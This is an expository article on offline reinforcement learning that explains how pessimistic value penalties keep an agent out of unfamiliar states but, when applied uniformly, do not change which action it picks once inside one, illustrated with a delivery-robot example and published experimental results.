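# Avoiding unfamiliar states and acting cautiously once in them under pessimistic value estimates

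## Offline data, pessimistic values and the two decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to choose. The agent usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, often someone else's, and tries nothing itself before it is put into use. This suits fields in which experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where an agent could learn from the treatment histories of past patients but could hardly experiment on new ones.

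No dataset covers every situation, so designers often lower an agent's value estimates where the data give little support. This pessimism tends to keep the agent away from situations it knows little about. It may still end up in one, and a low value estimate does not by itself determine how it should act there. Avoiding unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously in them are therefore separate problems.

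### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The outcome may be partly random, but it depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions in states, and the agent aims to find one that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Most work discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size.

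Two quantities summarise the future. The state value V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from s onwards under the agent's policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. One equation links them:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (expected V(s′))

Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, turns this equation into a training rule called the Bellman update. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), it moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Because the target contains another estimate, errors in one estimate can spread to others. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, which is called the greedy choice, or argmax.

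An agent can compare the Q-values of all actions when there are only four, but not when each action is a set of motor torques. Actor-critic methods therefore train a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to output an action directly. Training adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high Q-values. After training, the actor normally picks the action alone, without comparing Q-values. In a state unlike any in the data, a greedy agent's action therefore depends on how its Q-values extrapolate, while an actor-critic agent's action depends on how its actor extrapolates. Levine and colleagues warn of erroneous actions in both cases.

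### Why unsupported actions look too good

As *For SALE* (2023) points out, the states used in training always come from the dataset, but the action in the Bellman target often comes from the policy being learned. The update may therefore need Q(s′,a′) for an action nobody ever took in s′. A neural network still outputs a value for that action, but without similar data nearby, the value can be arbitrarily far off. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

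Even if these errors average zero, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because maximisation favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

The update then passes the excess back to the states that lead there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "overestimation cascade". In an idealised case where the maximum adds the same excess b at every state, the error in Q settles at γb/(1−γ), which is 99b when γ = 0.99. An agent that can still experiment corrects the estimate by trying the overrated action and getting a poor reward, but an offline agent cannot do this.

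Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much damage this does by training a standard actor-critic algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents purely offline on three kinds of data: a million steps of noisy and varied behaviour, the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases the offline agent did clearly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates became unstable or diverged. The second case is the strongest evidence, because both agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm, and only one of them had collected the data. With expert data, the offline agent soon learned to take non-expert actions whose values it had extrapolated too high.

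Levine and colleagues reproduce experiments on another simulated robot in which performance rose and then collapsed as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) finds that two of the usual stabilisers of online learning, double Q-learning (two estimators, each used to check the other) and target networks (slowly updated copies used for the targets), reduce the overestimation only slightly.

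### The case for pessimism

If value estimates without enough data to support them are often wrong, and the agent seeks out the overestimates, an obvious fix is to lower those estimates. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gave this idea a theoretical basis. The argument is easiest to see with a single state and several actions. An action recorded twice, with lucky rewards both times, can have a higher average reward than a good action recorded a thousand times. An agent that goes by averages then picks the lucky one. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

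For longer problems they split the shortfall of a learned policy, compared with the best possible one, into parts. Define the error at a state and action as the value that a correct one-step update would give minus the agent's estimate, so that an overestimate counts as a negative error. Then:

shortfall = − (errors along the learned policy's path) + (errors along the best policy's path) + optimisation error

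The learned policy favours actions whose values are overestimated, so it accumulates negative errors along its path, and the minus sign in the first part of the shortfall turns them into a loss. A sufficiently large penalty makes every error zero or positive, with high probability, so the first part can no longer add to the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove that this remaining uncertainty cannot be eliminated, so pessimism cannot make up for missing data.

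Practical methods followed the same reasoning. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) train the Q-function so that the policy's expected value under it is a lower bound on the true value. Other methods penalise uncertainty or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many such methods are too pessimistic and so limit how well the agent generalises. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) want the field to move beyond conservatism, but in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* they still describe it as the dominant design principle.

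### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

The discussion so far has mostly been about unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Unfamiliar states are a separate problem, but research papers call both "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

An unfamiliar state is one that is absent from the dataset or very rare in it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the state has probability density zero in the dataset, and the problem arises when the deployed policy can reach it. Including rare states is more useful in practice, because a state seen once or twice gives an agent little more information than one never seen. In continuous spaces, exact states hardly ever recur, so familiarity depends on whether the dataset contains enough similar states.

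An unfamiliar action is an action that the dataset does not contain, or hardly contains, in a state that is itself familiar. Ni and colleagues supply a precise form. They define the behavioural support of a state s as the set of actions whose relative frequency in s exceeds a small threshold ε:

supp(s) = { a : Pr(a | s) > ε }

In a familiar state, an action outside this set is unfamiliar. The set is empty for a state that never occurs in the data. The formula does not detect rare states, though, because if a state occurs exactly once, the action taken there has a relative frequency of 100% and counts as supported. Identifying unfamiliar states therefore requires a separate test.

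Mao and colleagues likewise define OOD actions only in familiar states, because training visits only those states. The restriction also keeps the term informative, since every action would be OOD in a state missing from the dataset.

Unfamiliar actions distort training through the targets, while unfamiliar states cause trouble mainly after deployment. Kumar and colleagues note that the Bellman update never evaluates the Q-function at out-of-distribution states, although the policy may meet such states in use. (A state where a recording breaks off is a borderline case, because the update may need its value even though the data contain no action taken there.) Training therefore does nothing to correct the estimates in unfamiliar states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) add in *Dealing with the Unknown* that the data hold no information about the rewards in those states, and so none about the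 Q-values.

### How an agent gets into an unfamiliar state

Mao and colleagues name three origins.

- **An unfamiliar action.** Constraints on the learned policy are imperfect, so it sometimes takes an action the data do not support, and the action leads somewhere the data do not cover.
- **Chance in the environment.** The agent may start in a state outside the dataset, or a familiar action in a familiar state may have an outcome that never came up while the data were being collected.
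- **An outside disturbance.** Wind or a person's interference can push a robot into a state that its own actions would not have produced.

Better choices help most against the first of these. An agent can reduce the role of chance by avoiding actions with uncertain outcomes, but it cannot choose its starting state or rule out a shove. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a policy meant to do better than the recorded behaviour has to differ from it, and will therefore visit a different distribution of states. Some drift is therefore to be expected more generally, since an agent forbidden any departure could only imitate the recorded behaviour.

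Agents that learn by imitation have this problem too. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with a bound from earlier work on imitation learning, which holds even if the learner is given the optimal action for every state in its dataset. Here ε is now the learner's error rate on states like those in the data, and H is the number of steps in a trial. The best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can also get correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1. They differ because one mistake can take the agent into unfamiliar states, where its low error rate no longer applies and where it may stay, making mistakes until the trial ends. The agent's actions after it enters unfamiliar states can therefore matter more than the step that took it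 there.

### Two decisions

Call the unfamiliar state u. An agent may face two decisions about it:

1. In a familiar state s, should it take an action that leads to u?
2. Once in u, which action should it take?

The first decision is a choice among actions in s, and u affects it only through its state value V(u). Lowering V(u) makes entering u less attractive. The second decision is a choice among actions in u, so it depends on the order of the values Q(u,a), and lowering all of them together may not change that order. An agent can also face the second decision without having made the first, if chance or a disturbance puts it in u.

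One small example covers both decisions. It uses no discounting (γ = 1), so values are sums of rewards. Jin and colleagues also use no discounting for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

In the familiar state s, the agent has two actions. "Keep" continues along a well-recorded route and is worth 8, which the agent estimates accurately. "Shortcut" leads to u, with no reward on the way. The dataset contains a few instances of the shortcut, enough to show where it goes, but the recordings end at u. A delivery robot faces a similar choice when it can stay in a corridor it knows or turn into a passage for which it has almost no data.

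The agent has three actions in u. "Return" goes back to familiar states, "stop" halts on the spot, and "press on" continues down the passage. The estimates below are the agent's learned estimates before any pessimistic penalty.

| Action in u | True value | Learned estimate before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 6 | 5 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 |
| Press on | −50 | 9 |

The agent has access only to the right-hand column. The estimate for "return" is slightly too low, and the one for "stop" is correct. The estimate for "press on" is 59 too high, and nothing in the dataset could have corrected it.

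## How pessimism keeps an agent out of unfamiliar states

Before any penalty, the highest estimate in u is 9, for "press on", so V(u) = 9. The shortcut earns no reward on the way, so its estimated value is also 9, and a greedy agent prefers it to "keep" at 8. Once in u, the agent would press on and end up with −50.

### How a low value travels back

Suppose the designer subtracts 20 from the value of every action in u. The estimates there become −15 for "return", −18 for "stop" and −11 for "press on", so V(u) = −11. The Bellman update on a recorded shortcut now has this target:

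r + γ · max Q(u,a′) = 0 + 1 · (−11) = −11

Training moves Q(s, shortcut) towards −11, so "keep", valued at 8, becomes the better action and the agent stays in the corridor. The penalty keeps the agent out of u but leaves the estimate for "press on" 39 above the true value.

In this example, the low value doesn't spread back past s. V(s) is 8, the larger of 8 and −11, so the value estimates of earlier states don't fall. Without "keep", V(s) would be −11, and the next updates would lower the value of any action that leads to s. The low value keeps spreading back until it reaches a state with a good alternative. An agent can therefore learn to avoid even familiar states if every path from them ends in u.

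The penalty has less effect when the unfamiliar state is many steps away or unlikely to be reached. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 20 that is 100 steps ahead lowers the present value by only about 7. If the shortcut led to u one time in ten and otherwise to a familiar state worth 10, it would be worth 0.1 · (−11) + 0.9 · 10 = 7.9, barely less than "keep". Halving the penalty would raise this to 8.9, and the agent would take the shortcut.

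The example simply assumes a penalty on the actions in u. Actual algorithms apply their pessimism in different places, and some never touch V(u).

### Lowering unfamiliar actions in familiar states

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the usual training loss. It chooses the Q-function that minimises

α · [ average Q(s,a) for a from μ − average Q(s,a) for a from the data ] + ½ · average (Q(s,a) − target)²

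Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high Q-values, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The first average pushes down the Q-values of the actions that currently look best, while the second pushes those of the recorded actions back up. In one common variant, a smooth version of the maximum over actions, log Σ exp Q(s,a), replaces the first average.

If a table stores the Q-values, one update has a simple solution. Write p(a|s) for the frequency of action a in the data for state s:

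new Q(s,a) = target − α · ( μ(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose α = 1, there are two actions, and μ equals the current policy. If the policy picks one action 90% of the time but that action makes up only 10% of the data, its estimated value falls by 8 points. The other action, picked 10% of the time but making up 90% of the data, gains about 0.9. The policy's average value still falls by about 7.1. This is why Kumar and colleagues can prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is a lower bound on its true value, although the estimates for single actions may be too high. Dropping the second average gives a lower bound for every action in those states but increases underestimation.

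Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this underestimation with targets that span several recorded steps instead of one. These targets keep the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour. Kim and Oh report better results than single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets.

In every term of the CQL objective, including the penalty, s comes from the dataset. Standard CQL therefore never trains the values in an unfamiliar state. In the robot example it may still lower "shortcut", which is rare in s, but it would lower it just as much if the passage led to a well-known room. It leaves the estimates in u alone, so the target for the shortcut remains 9. (PessORL, the method from *Dealing with the Unknown*, adds a penalty on the state values themselves; it belongs with the methods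 for going back to familiar states.)

### Penalising predicted transitions

Model-based methods first train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent then trains on the model's predictions, so it can reach unfamiliar states in simulation, where the designer can penalise them.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted to allow some of these excursions. Recorded behaviour is often mediocre, they argue, and the new task may differ from the recorded one, so an agent sometimes has good reason to leave the data. Their method makes it pay for doing so:

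r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · e(s,a)

The quantity e(s,a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into lost reward. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, λ = γ · r_max / (1−γ) is enough, which is 99 for r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. An error estimate of 0.2 for each action in u would then give a penalty of 19.8, almost the same as in the example. The penalty first lowers the values of the actions in u, and the Bellman update then lowers the value of "shortcut".

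A bound on the model's prediction error determines λ. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return by the discounted sum of its one-step errors, where each error is the value of the predicted next state minus the value of the real one. Subtracting an upper limit on that error from the reward at every step gives a total no higher than the true return. An agent that maximises the penalised reward therefore maximises a lower bound on its true return.

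The proof requires e(s,a) to be an upper limit, but in practice Yu and colleagues use the learned model's predicted variance, which isn't guaranteed to be one. Variance can also be high when the data cover a transition well but its outcome is random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement among an ensemble of models trained on the same data as the typical measure in such methods, because it is meant to reflect missing data and not randomness. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to train controllers for real robots.

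*MOReL* (2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. A detector sorts all state-action pairs into known and unknown. The simulated world then changes as follows:

- next state = HALT if (s,a) is unknown, and the model's prediction otherwise
- reward = −κ if (s,a) is unknown, and r(s,a) otherwise

HALT is an absorbing state: the agent can never leave it and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With γ = 0.99, one unknown action therefore brings a total discounted penalty of 100κ. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the detector used in practice, which labels a state-action pair unknown if the next-state predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold.

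Yu and colleagues point out that an agent under a gradual penalty can take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas MOReL ends the simulated trial at the first unknown step. This makes MOReL the stronger deterrent, but it also loses more reward when the best route crosses a small gap in the data. In *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), this loss depends on the expected value of γ^T, where T is the time at which the best policy first meets an unknown state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 if the gap comes after 10 steps and 0.007 if it comes after 500.

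The penalty in HALT matters because ending a trial without one does not always deter the agent. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated trial at an unknown pair but gives the terminal state a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. This deters an agent whose familiar options are worth 8, but it would attract the agent if all its familiar options had negative values.

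### Counting visits

When states recur exactly, as in a small grid, an algorithm can simply count. The formula below is the one that Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) use in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*; they adapt it from the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. If n(s,a) is the number of times the data show action a in state s, then

Q(s,a) = average of (r + V(s′)) over those records − β / √n(s,a), if n(s,a) > 0

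Q(s,a) = V_min, if n(s,a) = 0

The penalty is β/2 after four records and β/20 after four hundred. V_min is a value at or below the worst possible return. In a state u with no records, every action has the value V_min, so V(u) = V_min. This has the same effect as the penalty of 20 in the example, and it doesn't require a model of u.

Under a count-based penalty, a rare state is considered uncertain even when every record of it contains the same action, whereas CQL relies on the relative frequencies of actions. In continuous spaces, states rarely repeat exactly, so a count-based penalty needs a substitute for raw counts.

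### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues argue that, over a whole trial, these penalties make a sufficiently pessimistic agent behave approximately as if it were maximising the recorded reward under the constraint that it never visits a state-action pair outside the data. This constraint follows from the penalties without anyone programming it, and Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency a survival instinct.

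Their proof considers all the reward functions that agree with the dataset but may fall as low as −R elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all of them, including one that subtracts a large penalty for each state-action pair outside the data. A policy that often leaves the data would do badly under that function. A larger R makes the algorithm more pessimistic and allows fewer departures from the data.

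The theorem's coverage assumption is that the data give positive probability to every state and action that the optimal policy visits from its starting states. At least one policy can then stay within the data indefinitely. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the agent's probability of having left the recorded states, averaged over time with discounting, is small and shrinks with more data and more pessimism. A second result, that the agent also performs well on the true task, requires the further assumption that policies that stay within the data are good ones, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias.

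They prove that several algorithms are pessimistic enough, including MOReL and a variant of MOPO with a large penalty outside the data. CQL is not among these algorithms. They also leave the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data out of their analysis, though they acknowledge it may matter in practice.

An agent can leave the data even by taking an action the data support. In the robot example, the dataset includes "shortcut" in s, so an imitator may take it and reach u, where the recordings end and no action has support. A pessimistic agent avoids the shortcut because the low V(u) has already lowered its value estimate for taking it in s.

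Li and colleagues show the same effect in a 5-by-5 gridworld, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The dataset holds 100 copies of one optimal route and 400 copies of a route that ends at the lava. Behaviour cloning, which copies the most frequent action in each state, walks into the lava and scores −1.19. The count-based agent reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible score. It does so with true, zero, random or negated rewards.

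The rewards make no difference because the agent gets its information from where the recordings end. The recordings contain no action after the step into the lava, so the state there has the value V_min, and this low value propagates back along the route. At the key, the agent can stay for the rest of the episode. V_min was enough to produce this behavior, and the penalty β/√n was unnecessary because the world is deterministic. If the recordings had ended at the key and continued through the lava, the agent would have avoided the key instead, because the mechanism steers it away from missing data regardless of why the data are missing.

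### Experiments with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents on larger problems. They compared true rewards with rewards that were zero everywhere, drawn at random between 0 and 1, or negated. The table gives average scores for simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert 100. ATAC is an actor-critic method with provable pessimism. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies, and "medium-expert" data from both medium and expert behaviour.

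| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
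| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, ATAC was trained on Hopper's negated reward. The true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward favours falling over. ATAC still kept the robot upright for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the recorded behaviour. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so long recordings are also good ones, and an agent that tries to stay within the data learns to remain upright.

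The effect weakens on the replay data, where an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. It largely disappears for Cheetah, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps regardless of quality. On four of the five Cheetah datasets, ATAC with wrong rewards scored higher than the recorded behaviour, but only about as well as behaviour cloning. On the fifth, the medium-expert data in the table, it scored well below the recorded behaviour. Results on 15 robot-arm tasks were mixed. ATAC with negated rewards succeeded 92% of the time at inserting a peg, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning, but 69% of the time at opening a drawer, compared with 88% for behaviour cloning.

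A control experiment suggests that something other than wrong rewards caused CQL's collapse on Walker. For the runs with wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues had deleted the last record of each fall, since an agent could otherwise remain "within the data" by falling. With the same records deleted and the true rewards restored, CQL scored only 2.1 on Walker. They suspect unstable training. CQL lowers values only in recorded states, which may also contribute, because the deletion leaves each recording of a fall ending in a state for which the data show no action, and CQL does not lower the values there. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

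The deletion also inflates one of the more striking comparisons. On Hopper data from random behaviour, ATAC stayed up for 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the negated one. With the true reward and the same records deleted, it stayed up for 567 steps. Li and colleagues also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward type by testing agents in the simulator and comparing their true scores. A designer with only the wrong rewards and no simulator could not do this.

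In a separate safety test, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. They report that ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. They also warn that if the data is biased against the designer's aims, even correct rewards would not produce the right behaviour.

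Later evidence is sparser and less direct. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains an insulin controller on rewards learned from patients' preferences. Performance deteriorated significantly only once all the labels were wrong, and the paper suggests that pessimism may explain this robustness, citing Li and colleagues. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), simple reward labels were enough for braking in easy scenes, but scenes with hidden pedestrians required more informative labels. This fits the claim that the data can substitute for the reward only when staying within the data is already good behaviour. Neither result separates the effect of pessimism from the effects of the algorithms' other features.

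### What avoidance requires

A low V(u) protects the agent only if the agent can predict which actions lead to u. In the example, a few recordings showed where the shortcut goes, but a rare outcome may not appear in the data at all. If "keep" led to u once in 100 attempts and the data contained 30 attempts, there would be a 74% chance that none of them ended in u. No update would then carry V(u) back to "keep". A count-based penalty would help a little because it lowers the estimated value of every action with few records, but it would not use any information about u.

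The agent also needs a familiar alternative to u. If "keep" is unavailable, the agent enters u however low V(u) is. The coverage assumption of Li and colleagues guarantees a familiar alternative along the optimal route, but a real dataset may not satisfy that assumption, for instance if a closed door blocks the only corridor in the recordings.

Finally, the agent has to start in a state that the data covers. The argument concerns the choice the agent makes in s, before it reaches u. A robot switched on in the middle of the unknown passage had no chance to avoid it. The theorem likewise covers trials that begin in states from which the optimal policy stays within the data.

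All three conditions fail when an outside disturbance puts the robot in an unfamiliar state. Suppose a passer-by shoves it out of the corridor and into u. No recorded action produces that transition, so training cannot link u's low value to any action. Knowing that a shove was 5% likely at each step would not change the robot's choice if every action carried the same risk. The value of "Keep" would fall from 8 to 7.05 and that of a familiar alternative from 7 to 6.1, so the robot would still choose "Keep". After the shove, its situation is the same as if it had started in u.

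Simulations with legged robots suggest that such disturbances are a practical weakness. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) reports that policies trained offline lost more reward than policies trained online when the tests altered their actions. A four-legged robot's average reward fell below zero when the alterations were chosen to do the most harm. The paper attributes the difference to insufficient experience in offline training, but the loss in reward alone is not enough to determine how much of it occurred in unfamiliar states.

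After being shoved, the delivery robot can no longer choose "keep" and has to pick from "return" at −15, "stop" at −18 and "press on" at −11.

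## Why a low value does not choose an action inside an unfamiliar state

A greedy robot presses on because that action has the highest of the three values, −11. It would also press on without the penalty, when the values were 5, 2 and 9. Subtracting 20 from each value changed what the robot does in the corridor but not in the passage.

The general argument has three premises:

1. In u, the agent chooses by comparing the values of the available actions with each other.
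2. Pessimism lowers all of those values by the same amount.
3. Lowering every value by the same amount leaves the comparisons unchanged.

If all three hold, pessimism does not affect the agent's action in u. The third always holds because it is arithmetic. The first two depend on the algorithm, and each fails for some common methods.

### Why a common penalty cancels out

Write c(u) for a state-level penalty, which is the same for every action in u. For any two actions a and b,

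(Q(u,a) − c(u)) − (Q(u,b) − c(u)) = Q(u,a) − Q(u,b)

The gap between a and b stays the same, so the action with the highest value before the penalty still has the highest value afterwards. This is true for any size of c(u), so the robot would still press on with a penalty of 20,000.

Some agents choose at random but favour actions with higher values. The usual rule is the softmax:

Pr(a | u) = exp(Q(u,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(u,b)/τ)

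The temperature τ sets how often the agent takes actions with lower values. The penalty multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by exp(−c(u)/τ), and this factor cancels. With τ = 2, the robot presses on 86% of the time, with or without the penalty.

The same holds for continuous actions such as motor torques. An agent can improve a torque by following the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action, ∇_a Q(u,a). Since c(u) does not depend on a, it does not affect the slope.

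Wiewiora (2011) generalizes this result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He calls a policy advantage-based if its action probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in the state does not change such a policy. Greedy and softmax policies are advantage-based, and so are ε-greedy policies, which are greedy except for an occasional random action.

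Wiewiora studies potential-based shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) restates Wiewiora's result that shaping lowers the learned Q-values by the potential but leaves the policy the same.

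A comparison with shaping shows why a penalty on u can change the robot's choice in s without changing its choice in u. Let Φ be 20 in u and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then lowers the three values in u to −15, −18 and −11, exactly as the penalty did. But it also adds a reward of 20 for entering u, so the shortcut is worth 20 + (−11) = 9, and the robot still prefers it to "keep" at 8. A pessimistic penalty adds no such reward, so it keeps the robot in the corridor.

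The proof does not cover rules that compare a value with a fixed number. For example, if a rule hands control to a mentor when V(u) drops below −10, the penalty triggers a handover by lowering V(u) from 9 to −11. The low value then determines who chooses, but the mentor still has to pick the action.

### Ties, common penalties and separate penalties

The second premise describes only one way of being pessimistic. The table compares it with two others, using a floor of −100 as an example.

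| Values in u | Return | Stop | Press on | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5 | 2 | 9 | Press on |
| Same floor for every action | −100 | −100 | −100 | Tie |
| Same penalty of 20 | −15 | −18 | −11 | Press on |
| Penalties of 3, 1 and 30 | 2 | 1 | −21 | Return |
| True values | 6 | 2 | −50 | Return |

A count-based algorithm gives every action in u the floor value when u has no records, and MOReL does the same if its detector labels every action in u unknown. The actions then tie exactly, so the agent's choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If it takes the first action in the list, the robot returns only if "return" is listed first. If it picks at random, the average true value is (6 + 2 − 50)/3 = −14. A neural network rarely outputs three identical numbers, so small approximation errors would determine the choice instead.

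Methods that allow only supported actions have a related problem. In a state missing from the data, no action is supported under Ni and colleagues' definition, so the designer has to add another rule for such states.

Under a common penalty, the agent follows the estimates it would have had without pessimism, including their errors. If ten disturbances put the robot in u, it presses on all ten times, whereas with random tie-breaking it would do so about three times. This consistency helps when the estimates happen to be in the right order. If the original estimate for "press on" had been 1 instead of 9, the robot would have returned every time under the common penalty, while the floor would have erased the order of the estimates.

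Only action-level penalties can correct a wrong ranking of actions, and only the differences between them matter. In the example, "return" beats "press on" if the penalty for pressing on is larger by more than 4. It beats "stop" if its penalty exceeds the one for stopping by less than 3. A penalty of 30 for pressing on and penalties of 3 and 1 for the other two actions meet both conditions, and they would still do so if 100 were added to each. Such penalties could come from disagreement within an ensemble.

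Penalties are seldom exactly equal across actions, so many agents will fall somewhere between these cases. A network that has learned to give low values around u may accidentally lower the values of some actions more than others. Unequal penalties help only if the more dangerous actions get the larger penalties.

A penalty on individual actions must also apply in the unfamiliar state u to affect the choice there. CQL's penalty depends on the relative frequencies of actions in a state, which are undefined if u has no records. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares CQL's penalty with an explicit uncertainty estimate. This estimate can be computed for any state and action, but the paper's training rule subtracts it only at recorded state-action pairs. To influence the choice in u, the designer would also have to subtract it in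 simulated transitions or when the agent picks its action.

### Actors that never compare values

The first premise is false for an agent whose actor network picks the action without using the critic. The action in u then depends on how the actor extrapolates, so the robot could press on even if its critic assigned the values 2, 1 and −21.

Mao and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as "uncontrolled". They compared the states that trained agents visited with those in the medium-expert Cheetah data. CQL and TD3BC, an actor-critic method that also imitates the data, often reached states far outside the dataset. Many of these states had extremely low values even for an optimal policy, which the researchers approximated by training another agent online until it stopped improving. Much of the loss in value therefore came from entering these states, before the agents chose an action in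 them. The comparison does not measure how much better the agents could have acted once there.

The way a state is represented can change what a policy does away from its training data, even when no value estimates are involved. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals in a maze by imitation alone. They then replaced each of the robot's two position coordinates with 32 smooth step functions of it, which kept exactly the same information. The policy's errors on training states and on held-out recorded states hardly changed, but its errors on the states it visited in use fell, and it reached its goals much more often.

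### When crashing looks better than caution

So far, the penalty has been a single amount subtracted from the values in u. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, so an action's value includes the penalties on all later steps. Even if every step in the passage has the same penalty, actions can differ in total penalty because different numbers of penalised steps follow them. This can favour actions that lead back to familiar states, but also actions that end the episode quickly.

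Suppose the robot pays 1 for each step in the passage, earns nothing else, and gets no further rewards or penalties once the episode ends. It can crash at once, or drive carefully for ten steps until the episode ends safely. Without discounting, the two options are worth:

- crash: −1 + 0 = −1
- drive carefully: 10 · (−1) + 0 = −10

A greedy agent that predicts both outcomes correctly will crash. Careful driving becomes better only if the reward for arriving safely is more than 9 or a crash adds a penalty of more than 9.

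Under MOReL's rule, the agent has no reason to prefer driving carefully to crashing if both options begin with an unknown action. Both lead straight to HALT, and each is worth −100 for κ = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the ten careful steps kept the agent in the simulation with a reward of −1 each, and only the crash led to HALT, driving carefully would be worth about −9.6 and crashing −100. Absorbing states therefore help with this choice only if crashing leads to them and driving carefully avoids them.

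Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and show that for a value-maximising agent, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with reward 0. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

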